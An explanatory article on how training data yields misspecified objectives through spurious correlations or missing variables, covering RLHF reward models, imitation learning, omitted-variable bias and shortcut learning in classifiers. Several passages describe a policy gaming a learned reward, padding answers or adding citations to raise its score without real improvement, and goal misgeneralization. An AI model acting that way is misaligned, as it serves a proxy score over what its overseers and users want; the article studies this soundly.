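# Spurious correlation and missing information as two causes of misspecified objectives

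## What is a misspecified objective, and how can training data produce one?

A misspecified objective is a goal, written or learned, whose best achievable outcome differs from what the people training a system wanted. In machine learning, engineers seldom program behaviour line by line. They write an objective or collect data that defines one, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the system until it does well on that objective. If the objective is slightly wrong, the procedure still optimises the system for it.

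Sometimes an objective is misspecified because a person wrote a bad formula for it. Often, however, the system learns its objective from data, such as recordings of an expert at work or human judgements about which of two outputs is better. This data can produce the wrong objective even when the recordings are genuine and the judges are sincere. An irrelevant feature may accompany the relevant one so regularly that the learner cannot tell from the data which one matters. In other cases, the learner or the person judging it may never have had access to the relevant feature.

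### How a system acquires an objective

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the program observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy starts out random, so the temperature swings wildly. Switching the heater on in a cold room brings more reward, so over many trials the policy settles into doing that. The objective is the expected total reward over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

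A thermostat's reward can be written in one line, but nobody has a comparable line for careful driving or a helpful answer. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, recommends learning from an expert partly because designers struggle to turn their preferences into a mathematical function, and an optimiser may exploit that function in ways they did not intend. Imitation learning methods train a policy from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest, behaviour cloning, is ordinary prediction and uses no reward. Training adjusts the policy until its actions match what the expert did in each situation in the dataset. Inverse reinforcement learning pursues the same goal less directly, by inferring a reward function that would account for the expert's behaviour and then training a policy to maximise it.

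People can often recognise good work that they could not demonstrate, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is a trained estimate, whereas a reward function like the thermostat's is a fixed part of the environment. The reward model therefore inherits any flaws in the judgements or in the choice of examples.

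The judges supply only verdicts of the form "A is better than B", so the method needs a bridge from verdicts to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The formula gives every output a score r, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give even odds, a one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Adding ten to every score changes none of these chances, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. The formula doesn't represent why a judge preferred A, so any feature of the text that helps predict the verdicts will improve the fit.

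Developers can also train directly on a reward they already have, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and preference tuning as part of how language models are currently trained. Even when the reward is correct, an agent can learn the wrong objective. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) cites work on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent receives the true reward throughout training but learns to pursue a feature that merely occurred alongside it.

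### Held-out accuracy and distribution shift

The standard check on a trained system is to set some of the data aside before training and test the system on it afterwards. The share of these held-out cases that the system gets right is its held-out accuracy. A system that does well on its training data but badly on held-out data has overfitted, meaning it has memorised examples without finding a pattern that applies to new cases. The check is good at detecting overfitting, but the held-out cases normally come from the same source as the training cases, so they contain the same coincidences.

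Distribution shift is a difference between the cases seen in training and those met in use. Some shifts come from outside, as when a car trained in summer has to drive in snow. In imitation learning, the policy's own actions also cause a shift. Demonstrations cover the situations that the expert got into, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes how a small error puts a cloned policy in a slightly unfamiliar state, where its predictions are worse, so the errors compound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods in robotics, gives the example of a misaligned grasp and concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is in control. Data gathered while the learner acts, known as on-policy data, would contain these states, which are mostly missing from recordings of the expert.

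A policy can drift in this way even when it relies on all the right features. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that the field has widely confused this drift with mistakes about causes, and the two do need separate treatment. Shift is an event that may expose thin coverage, a misleading correlation or a missing input.

Optimising a learned reward also causes a shift, because intervening on a variable is different from observing it. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain the difference with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the season affects both how long a farmer's sprinkler runs and how much rain falls. Someone who observes that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, and so about the rain. If they set it to ten minutes themselves, they learn nothing about either, because the season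 no longer determines how long the sprinkler runs.

Training a policy against a reward model resembles setting the sprinkler. Suppose that, among the answers people compared, longer ones tended to be more thorough. A reward model could then use length to predict fairly well which answers people preferred. But the policy controls length directly, so it can raise its score by padding its answers without making them more thorough. Lambert lists verbose, confident-sounding answers among the actual results of this process.

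Collecting more data of the same kind may not correct a misspecified objective. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why. The reward model learns from answers that the starting language model produced. It generally cannot reproduce human preferences exactly, so training finds the closest fit on those answers. Once the policy changes, its answers change, and the closest fit on the old answers is generally no longer the closest fit on the new ones. Even unlimited comparisons of old answers would only estimate the wrong fit more precisely.

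Researchers measure how far a policy has moved from its starting model with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two give every output the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the usual pattern, which earlier experiments established by using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. True quality first rises with the square root of the divergence, then stalls or falls even as further optimisation raises the learned score. The paper adds that the achievable gain also depends on the amount of data. The gain grows roughly with the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Taken literally, this law means that doubling the gain supported by 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.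 In the earlier experiments, the fixed reward model and the learned ones all read the same text, so over-optimisation, as this decline is called, can occur even when nothing is missing from the learner's input.

Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting by saying that an overfitted system fails at the task it was measured on, while an over-optimised one succeeds at a measure that never quite matched the task. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats overfitting as a special case of the same problem, Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once someone aims at it. In overfitting, that measure is the score on a finite sample. Lambert's distinction is more useful in practice because ordinary held-out data catches overfitting but can miss over-optimisation entirely.

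### The two causes

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driving policy cloned from video of human drivers. The video shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The driver brakes because of a pedestrian, and the braking turns on the light. But the light is on in nearly every frame of braking, so a policy that brakes when the light is on will match the recordings almost perfectly. It will also match held-out recordings, because the light works the same way in those. When this policy controls the car, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy has no cue to start braking.

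The dashboard light is a nuisance variable, meaning that the learner receives it as input and it correlates with the expert's choice without affecting it. The result is a spurious-correlation error. The frames contained everything the right rule requires, including the pedestrian, but too few showed a pedestrian with the light off or the light on with no pedestrian. Footage from a car with a dead bulb, for instance, would have supplied some of the missing frames.

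Now suppose the expert brakes on hearing another driver's horn, but the camera has no microphone. The horn is a hidden variable for the learner, though not for the expert, so the footage will contain frames that look alike but in which the expert sometimes brakes and sometimes drives on. If the expert brakes in 3% of such frames, the most the learner can get from them is that 3% probability of braking. Another thousand hours of silent video would make the estimate more precise but would not show when to brake. Standard imitation methods do not protect against this missing-information error because, as *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) points out, they assume that the imitator's observations match the expert's.

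In RLHF, the human evaluator may be the one missing information. Someone who compares two summaries without having read the original document cannot mark one down for an invented fact, however carefully they read the summaries.

Missing information can also lead a learner to rely on a spurious correlation. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a version of the brake-light example in which the learner cannot see the hazard that causes both the braking and the light. The learner may then rely on the light because it is the best predictor left. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* acknowledges that in a case like this, the poor performance would persist even with infinite data. Diagnosing a learner that relies on the brake light therefore requires knowing whether the camera captured the hazard.

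### Written mistakes and noisy labels

Both causes differ from a mistake in writing the objective down. A designer who rewards a thermostat only for low fuel use will get a heater that never comes on. No dataset caused this fault, and anyone can find it by reading the formula and asking what would maximise it. Tien and colleagues make this distinction when they contrast their study of learned rewards with earlier work on rewards that engineers wrote by hand. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. A designer may leave comfort out of the formula because the house has no sensor for it, which comes close to missing information.

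Random label noise arises when judges get tired, click the wrong button, or waver between two answers of similar quality. Aouad and colleagues represent this by dividing the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a noise scale. A one-point lead wins 73% of comparisons at a scale of 1, but only 56% at a scale of 4. The better answer still wins more often than not, so repeated comparisons recover the order. In their analysis, choosing the response that wins most often against the others gives a true reward that approaches the best available as the number of compared responses grows. By contrast, the error of the judge who cannot see the invented fact has no reason to cancel out over many comparisons.

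Noise can still do harm. Tien and colleagues simulated several kinds, including one that flipped each preference label with 10% probability. They found that noisy preferences made the learned rewards worse at guiding behavior, even though accuracy on test comparisons stayed high. In a finite dataset, noise can worsen a spurious correlation that cleaner labels might have exposed.

The two causes need different fixes. Taping over the dashboard corrects the brake-light error but does not supply the missing sound of the horn. That takes a microphone, which would not correct the brake-light error and may introduce new nuisance variables. De Haan and colleagues found that giving an imitator more information can make it drive worse. Removing irrelevant inputs does not always fix a spurious correlation, either. When Tien and colleagues tried it, a simulated robot arm became much better at reaching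 its target, but a feeding robot did not improve, because the misleading pattern involved the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the task required. They suggest that collecting preferences in rounds, with new queries chosen to fill gaps in the data, may reduce some of these failures, but they leave learning a reward that depends on unobservable features as an open problem.

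## How do spurious correlation and missing information differ mathematically?

Tien and colleagues show the difference with two causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In both, a learner fits a reward model to preferences, and human error and bias affect the preference labels but not the true reward r. In the graph for spurious correlation, r depends only on x, the relevant features that the learner observes. The learner also observes nuisance variables z, which may correlate with x but have no arrow to r. The graph for missing information adds an arrow to r from u, relevant features that the learner never observes.

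In both cases, the learner gets x, z and the labels, and training looks for a function of x and z that matches the labels. If the true reward doesn't depend on u, it is one of these functions, and the difficulty is picking it out from others that match the data equally well. If the true reward does depend on u, even the best function of x and z is wrong, unless x and z happen to determine u exactly. Tien and colleagues caution that the graphs show only a typical case, since a feature can matter in one context and not in another.

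In a table of training data with a row for each case and a column for each variable, a spurious-correlation error comes from missing rows, and a missing-information error comes from a missing column. People loosely call both situations "missing information".

### Missing rows

Suppose people rate a language model's answers, and all they care about is thoroughness, x. The learner also records length, z, on the same scale. The true reward is r = x, but in the training data every answer is exactly as long as it is thorough, so z = x in every row. The learner fits a weighted sum of the two columns. Any pair of weights that adds up to one reproduces every rating:

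ax + (1 − a)z = ax + (1 − a)x = x

The correct rule has a = 1. A rule with a = 0 rewards length alone and fits equally well, even on held-out rows. The ratings don't determine a, so its value depends on the training procedure. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, study the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all perfect fits. They choose it because earlier work found that gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, tends towards this solution. Here a² + (1 − a)² is smallest at a = 0.5, so the learned reward is 0.5x + 0.5z.

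A policy can vary length and thoroughness separately. If it writes a long, empty answer, with z = 10 and x = 0, it scores 5 but earns a true reward of 0. An answer without padding, with x = z = 4, scores only 4, so optimisation favours the padded one. No number of extra rows with z = x would repair the fit, but one row where z and x differ is enough. If a rater gives 0 to an answer with x = 0 and z = 1, the weight on length must be 0, and the old rows then require the weight on thoroughness to be 1.

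In real data, the correlation is seldom perfect. By a standard result for linear regression, the number of rows needed to estimate a weight to a given precision is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two columns. A correlation of 0.9 multiplies the number of rows needed by about 5, and one of 0.99 by about 50, while at a correlation of exactly 1 no number of rows is enough.

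With any correlation short of that, plain least squares gets the weights right on average. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves this for labels that depend only on recorded relevant features plus independent noise. But engineers often add a penalty on large weights, because it usually improves predictions, and the penalty brings the spurious correlation back. Suppose thoroughness (x) and length (z) each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.9. A penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights changes the best fit from x to roughly 0.73x + 0.23z, even with unlimited data. The paper also shows that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where a larger penalty strengthens the spurious correlation. An engineer who tunes the penalty on held-out data from the same source will therefore end up with a model that relies partly on length.

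Khani and Liang show that deleting a spurious feature does not always help, although deleting the length column would fix this example. In their smallest case, the true rule is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the only training row has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so it holds no information about x₂. A spurious feature s also equals 1 in that row. The minimum-norm fit is 2x₁ without s and x₁ + s with it. If s always equals x₁ + 2x₂, the fit that uses s is exactly right, and deleting s makes the predictions worse. If s equals x₁ − 2x₂, the same fit is worse than the one without s. The training row is identical in both cases, so it cannot show whether s will make up for the missing information about x₂.

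### A missing column

Now suppose that people value both clarity, x, and accuracy, u, so that r = x + u. The raters check every fact, but the learner's data include the number of citations, z, instead of accuracy. Careful writers check their facts and also cite more, so z and u have a correlation of 0.8. Adding a citation to a finished answer does not change its accuracy. The variables x, u and z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and x is independent of the other two.

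The best linear guess at u from z is 0.8z, so the best fit to the ratings is x + 0.8z. Its error, u − 0.8z, has variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. More rows bring the estimated weights closer to 1 and 0.8, but the error variance stays at 0.36.

Training has worked correctly here. Citations help predict the ratings of similar answers, because an answer with z = 2 is 1.6 points more accurate on average. But the score becomes misleading when a policy sets z itself. If the policy adds citations until z has risen by 5, the score rises by 4 and the true reward does not change.

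Engineers could break the correlation by adding and removing citations at random before anyone rates the answers. The best weight on z would then be 0, and a policy would gain nothing by padding its references. But the error variance would rise from 0.36 to 1, the full variance of u, because citations would no longer help predict u. The new fit would be worse at ranking answers that people have already written, but safer for training a policy. It would still give accuracy no weight, so a policy trained on it would sacrifice any amount of accuracy for a little more clarity. Only adding a column for u would remove the error, and the best weights on x, z and u would then be 1, 0 and 1.

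So citations became a spurious correlate, with a weight of 0.8, only because accuracy was missing. If no recorded variable had correlated with accuracy, the best fit would have used x alone. It would have left out accuracy but given every other variable the correct weight.

In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt gives the example of people who prefer cold drinks on warm days, where the sales data do not include temperature. Any recorded variable that correlates with temperature will then look like a reason for preferring cold drinks. He distinguishes this from overfitting because it persists even with plenty of data. He adds that a hidden variable can also make preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose answer A leads answer B by one point on the recorded features, while a hidden feature favours A by three points in half of such pairs and B by three points in the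 other half. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, judges pick A 98% of the time in the first half and 12% in the second, or 55% overall, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.2 points.

### Omitted-variable bias

Economists have a name for the unearned weight on citations, omitted-variable bias. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, define it as the difference between a variable's weight in a "long" regression, which includes the hidden variable, and its weight in a "short" one, which leaves it out. Citations have a weight of 0 in the long regression and 0.8 in the short one. Leaving aside its sign, the bias is a product of four factors:

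bias = |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

S compares the variation that the recorded data leave unexplained in the outcome with the variation they leave unexplained in the suspect variable. In the citation example it is √(0.36/1) = 0.6. C_Y measures how much of the outcome's unexplained variation the hidden variable accounts for, which here is all of it, so C_Y = 1. C_D compares how much of the suspect variable's variation the hidden variable explains with how much it leaves unexplained. Accuracy, the hidden variable, explains 64% of the variation in citations, so C_D = √(0.64/0.36) = 4/3. The last factor, ρ, is the correlation between the errors that the omission causes in predicting the outcome and in predicting the suspect variable. Its absolute value here is 1. The product is 1 × 1 × 4/3 × 0.6 = 0.8, as it should be.

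An analyst can compute only S from the recorded data. The other three factors involve u, so the analyst has to argue about them from outside knowledge. Such an argument can still be useful. If the analyst could show that no hidden variable explains more than 10% of the variation in citations, the formula would limit the bias to 0.2, and at least 0.6 of the weight would be genuine.

The factor ρ matters because a hidden variable can affect both the suspect variable and the outcome without causing bias. Bias arises only if its effects on the two are correlated. In an example from Chernozhukov and colleagues, the suspect variable is the square of a normally distributed variable U, and the outcome also depends on U. U accounts for everything the short regression leaves unexplained, but U and its square are uncorrelated, so leaving U out does not bias the weight.

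Without such outside knowledge, nobody can tell from x, z and r that the citation weight is wrong. If all the variables are normally distributed, exactly the same data would arise if each citation really were worth 0.8 points, with added random noise of variance 0.36. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) makes the same point about learning from logs of past actions. When a hidden variable affects both the action and the reward, the recorded data alone generally do not determine the action's effect.

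### More cases, different cases and new variables

Research on uncertainty has a related distinction. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that comes from ignorance and that more information could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that comes from randomness in the outcome itself. They acknowledge that the boundary blurs once the learner can add features. In one example, two classes overlap when plotted on a single feature, so some cases look irreducibly uncertain, but adding a second feature separates the classes completely. Likewise, the leftover 0.36 in the citation example counts as randomness as long as the columns stay fixed.

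The length example fits this scheme badly, because its uncertainty comes from ignorance but more data would not reduce it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition fails in such cases. In its construction, a hidden coin flip decides the labels in one region, but all the training data come from another region, where the labels are unrelated to the coin. No amount of that data gives any information about the coin, while a single label from the first region reveals it. Young concludes that "collect more data" and "collect different data" are separate recommendations, and that a single number for epistemic uncertainty conflates them.

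Having a few informative rows is not much better than having none. In a noisy version of the construction, the amount of data needed scales inversely with the share of rows from the informative region. If one row in a thousand comes from that region, and one in ten of the labels there is wrong, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the removable uncertainty remains after about 780 rows.

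More rows of the same kind may fail to fix either a spurious-correlation error or a missing-information error. A spurious-correlation error goes away once the learner has suitable *different* rows with the same columns. In the citation example, different rows can remove the misleading weight, but no rows can supply the missing information about accuracy.

Adding the missing column can leave the learner with too few rows. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifier uncertainty, notes that measuring more features reduces aleatoric uncertainty on average but typically increases epistemic uncertainty. Once the learner records accuracy, it has to separate accuracy from citations. Their correlation is 0.8, so by the 1/(1 − ρ²) rule this takes about 2.8 times as many rows as it would if they were uncorrelated.

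### Two meanings of "confounder"

In causal inference, a confounder is roughly a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) makes this precise by first defining the absence of confounding. Let A be an exposure, such as a treatment, and let Y_a be the outcome a person would have if their exposure were set to a. The effect of A is unconfounded given a set of variables S if, among people with the same values of S, Y_a is independent of the exposure they actually received. A confounder is then a pre-exposure variable that belongs to some minimal such S, meaning that the effect is no longer unconfounded given S if any variable is dropped from it. An older definition counted any variable associated with both exposure and outcome, but adjusting for some of those variables creates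 bias where there was none.

Machine learning papers often use "confounder" for the misleading feature itself rather than for a common cause. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, adapt the causal graph of Tien and colleagues to language models and call the length of a response a confounding factor. In the original graph, a feature in that position is a nuisance variable. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes this usage and recommends keeping "confounder" for the causal meaning. Its running example is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds by looking at the background. A bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to, so they are the confounder, and the background is only the misleading feature.

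In this sense of "confound", the two worked examples have the same structure. Thoroughness makes answers longer and earns high ratings, so it confounds length and rating. Accuracy is associated with more citations and earns high ratings, so it confounds citations and rating. But the data has a column for thoroughness and none for accuracy. An analyst could compare equally thorough answers of different lengths, if the data contained any, but comparing equally accurate answers with different numbers of citations would require knowing which answers were accurate.

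Some misleading correlations involve no confounder. Within a single frame of driving video, the brake light is an effect of braking, and a policy that predicts braking from the light treats that effect as a cause. Other misleading correlations come from the way people collected the data. The survey imagines a dataset in which only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Sampling photographs more fairly would remove that correlation, but not the one between waterbirds and water, which exists in the world. To remove that one, someone would have to seek out photographs of the rare waterbirds on land.

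### Overlap, unconfoundedness and sufficiency

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state conditions under which preference data do support causal conclusions. They treat a prompt and its two answers as a treatment and the judge's choice as the outcome. Write L(p; a, b) for the choice a person would make if shown answers a and b to prompt p, whether or not anyone ever shows them that pair. Three assumptions connect these hypothetical choices to the recorded ones:

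- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make for that prompt and pair.
- Unconfoundedness: the choices people would make are independent of which prompts and answers they get.
- Positivity, or overlap: every prompt and pair has a non-zero chance of appearing in the data.

Together they guarantee that the average of L(p; a, b) over all people equals the average recorded choice among those who saw the pair (a, b), so the correlation in the data has a causal meaning.

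Positivity cannot realistically hold for raw text, because almost all possible answers never appear in any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about underlying features, such as correctness or tone. Latent sufficiency means these features fully determine the reward. Latent positivity means every combination of them can occur. If both hold, along with consistency and unconfoundedness, the recorded choices about one pair of answers also apply to an unseen pair with the same features.

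A spurious-correlation error is a failure of overlap, meaning that some combinations of features never occur. In the length example, overlap fails once length is counted as a feature, because no answer is long but superficial. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the more realistic example of completeness and conciseness, which rarely occur together. They class such a near-failure as a statistical difficulty that enough data could in principle overcome. In an experiment, they found that test accuracy fell when the correlation between two features reversed after training.

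A missing-information error violates one of the other two assumptions. The citation example violates sufficiency, because clarity and citations do not determine the reward. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write that omitting any causal factor necessarily leads to omitted-variable bias. That is a little too strong, because Chernozhukov and colleagues omit an important variable in one case and get no bias. It is still a sensible default for text, where so many features correlate.

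Unconfoundedness fails when a hidden variable influences both what people see and how they judge it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon. Other users ask simpler questions and rarely see such answers. A reward model fitted to this data will overestimate how much the public enjoys technical language. If researchers assigned prompts at random, expertise would still affect the ratings, but it would no longer affect which answers each person rated. The estimated average preference would then be correct for the population as a whole, though it might suit neither group.

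Some hidden variables do no harm. A judge who likes a topic and scores every answer about it two points higher will still state the same preferences, because a comparison depends only on the difference between scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar doubt that prompt features often work this way. For instance, the ideal length is different for a summary than for a story, so the type of task changes which answer should be preferred.

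These assumptions are sufficient for valid conclusions but not necessary, and data from several environments may allow weaker ones. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) takes this approach in a theorem about when a method can recover the features that matter to the reward. The theorem assumes that environments differ only in their spurious features, and that the reward depends on the relevant features in the same way everywhere. It also assumes that, given the relevant features, the spurious ones carry no further information about the reward. The citation example violates this last assumption, because citations help predict the reward when the data has no column for accuracy. Such a guarantee covers missing rows but assumes that no relevant column is missing.

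### Who lacks the variable

In the citation example, the raters knew how accurate each answer was, but the learner had no record of it. Suppose instead that the raters have no time to check facts, so they make the best estimate of accuracy they can from the citations, while the learner has a fact-checking tool and records u. The ratings are now x + 0.8z. Training will give weights of 1 to clarity, 0.8 to citations and 0 to accuracy. The model will predict the ratings perfectly, but its error against the true reward will still have a variance of 0.36.

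| Who lacks accuracy (u) | Ratings | Best fit | Error variance against ratings | Error variance against true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner only | x + u | x + 0.8z | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Human judge only | x + 0.8z | x + 0.8z | 0 | 0.36 |
| Both | x + 0.8z | x + 0.8z | 0 | 0.36 |

All three situations produce the same learned reward and the same true error, but they look different to an engineer. When only the learner lacks the variable, the fit leaves some of the ratings unexplained, which hints that something is missing. When the judge lacks it, the fit can be perfect. The situations also need different repairs. A learner that already records accuracy gains nothing from a better fact-checking tool until the raters take accuracy into account. If both lack the variable, giving it only to the judge changes the ratings to x + u, which the learner cannot fully explain.

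With demonstrations, the person being imitated can also know more or less than the modeller assumes. Steinhardt and Evans discuss this for inverse reinforcement learning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted the walk and not the coffee. Conversely, if a driver takes a longer road because they have heard about a traffic jam, an algorithm without the traffic report may infer that they enjoy long drives.

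## How do the two errors appear in ordinary classifiers?

A classifier assigns each input to a category, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". Its answers do not affect which inputs it receives next, and no policy is being optimized to find outputs that score well. This makes each error easier to see on its own.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups failures that researchers had reported under many names as "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. For example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons using images in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: judging by shape, judging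 by location, and counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned the location rule. It did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere. A convolutional network could not have learned the location rule, because it processes a pattern the same way wherever it appears. The rule a network learns therefore depends on its design as well as its training data.

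The same thing happens with real images. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

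### The Waterbirds test

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset with a misleading correlation they could control. They placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds, so that about 95% of waterbirds appear on water and about 95% of landbirds on land. The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. They reported worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest test accuracy among the four groups.

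A network trained in the ordinary way was 97.3% accurate on average but only 60.0% accurate in its worst group. The average stays high because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by only half a percentage point. A network that predicted hair colour from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, was 94.8% accurate on average and 41.1% accurate in its worst group. Blond men were rare in that training set.

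No information is missing from Waterbirds, since every image shows the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks learn to recognise the birds at all. They trained one on images showing every bird against its usual background, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, almost as high as one trained on balanced backgrounds, so it could recognise the birds, but the background had overridden that evidence.

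### Why a few counterexamples are not enough

In the earlier example of length and thoroughness, one counterexample corrected the weights because the learner had only two columns and could not fit it any other way. An image network can use many other features to fit an exception. The Waterbirds network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, yet it often failed on new images of waterbirds on land.

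Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain how this can happen even when the true features predict the label perfectly. They study linear classifiers, where long training again favours small weights, in this case the smallest that separate the classes by a fixed margin. In their image data, separating more examples takes larger weights. The cheapest solution is therefore to use the background for most examples and the true features mainly for the exceptions. Let W be the size of the weights needed to classify every example by the true features alone, and V the size needed for just the exceptions. If the background is coded as +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies

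1 − 2√(V/W) ≤ w ≤ W/V − 1

When exceptions are so rare that V/W is 0.04, the background gets a weight of at least 0.6. As exceptions become as common as the other examples, V approaches W and the upper limit falls towards zero.

Stopping training after a finite time adds a second cause. Suppose the true feature always matches the label and the background matches it 95% of the time. The first gradient steps increase their weights in the ratio 1 to 0.9, since 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Later steps correct this slowly because the gradients shrink as the fit improves. The background's relative influence falls roughly as 1/ln t over training time t, so halving it can require extending training from a thousand steps to a million. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect by copying the majority images until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copies do not change which weights separate the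 classes, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the spurious feature.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) derives a formula for a related slowdown. Once a model has learned a spurious feature that matches the label in a share λ of cases, it learns the true feature at 4λ(1 − λ) times the normal speed, which is about a fifth of the normal speed when λ is 95%.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show how a model can fit the training cases where a shortcut fails without using the true feature. They gave a linear model 1,000 training cases with a perfect feature, a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 columns of random noise. The shortcut's values were ten times larger than the true feature's, so the shortcut needed only a small weight. The model reached 100% accuracy in training,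 but less than 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most training cases and fitted the rest by memorising their noise. This can happen even when a model has fewer weights than training cases, as this one did.

Puli and colleagues propose a loss that rises when a case's margin is too small or too large. A model that relies on the shortcut has larger margins on the majority of cases, where the shortcut works, than on the exceptions, so making the margins more even shifts weight towards the true feature.

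### Asthma and pneumonia

A missing-information error arose in a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One system learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account hosted by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble and seek care sooner.

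The dataset described each patient with 46 features, including age, heart rate, laboratory results and X-ray findings, but none recorded the treatment patients received after admission. As in the citation example, more records of the same kind could not expose the error, nor could held-out testing. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer model on data from the project, it predicted deaths among held-out patients better than the other methods they compared, but it too predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

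The model's low risk estimate for asthma patients is correct if they receive the usual care. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care, because sending an asthma patient home removes the treatment that made the risk low. Doctors suggested that intensive care explains the low risk, but the data can't confirm this because they don't record treatment. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same problem with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which their model also associated with lower risk.

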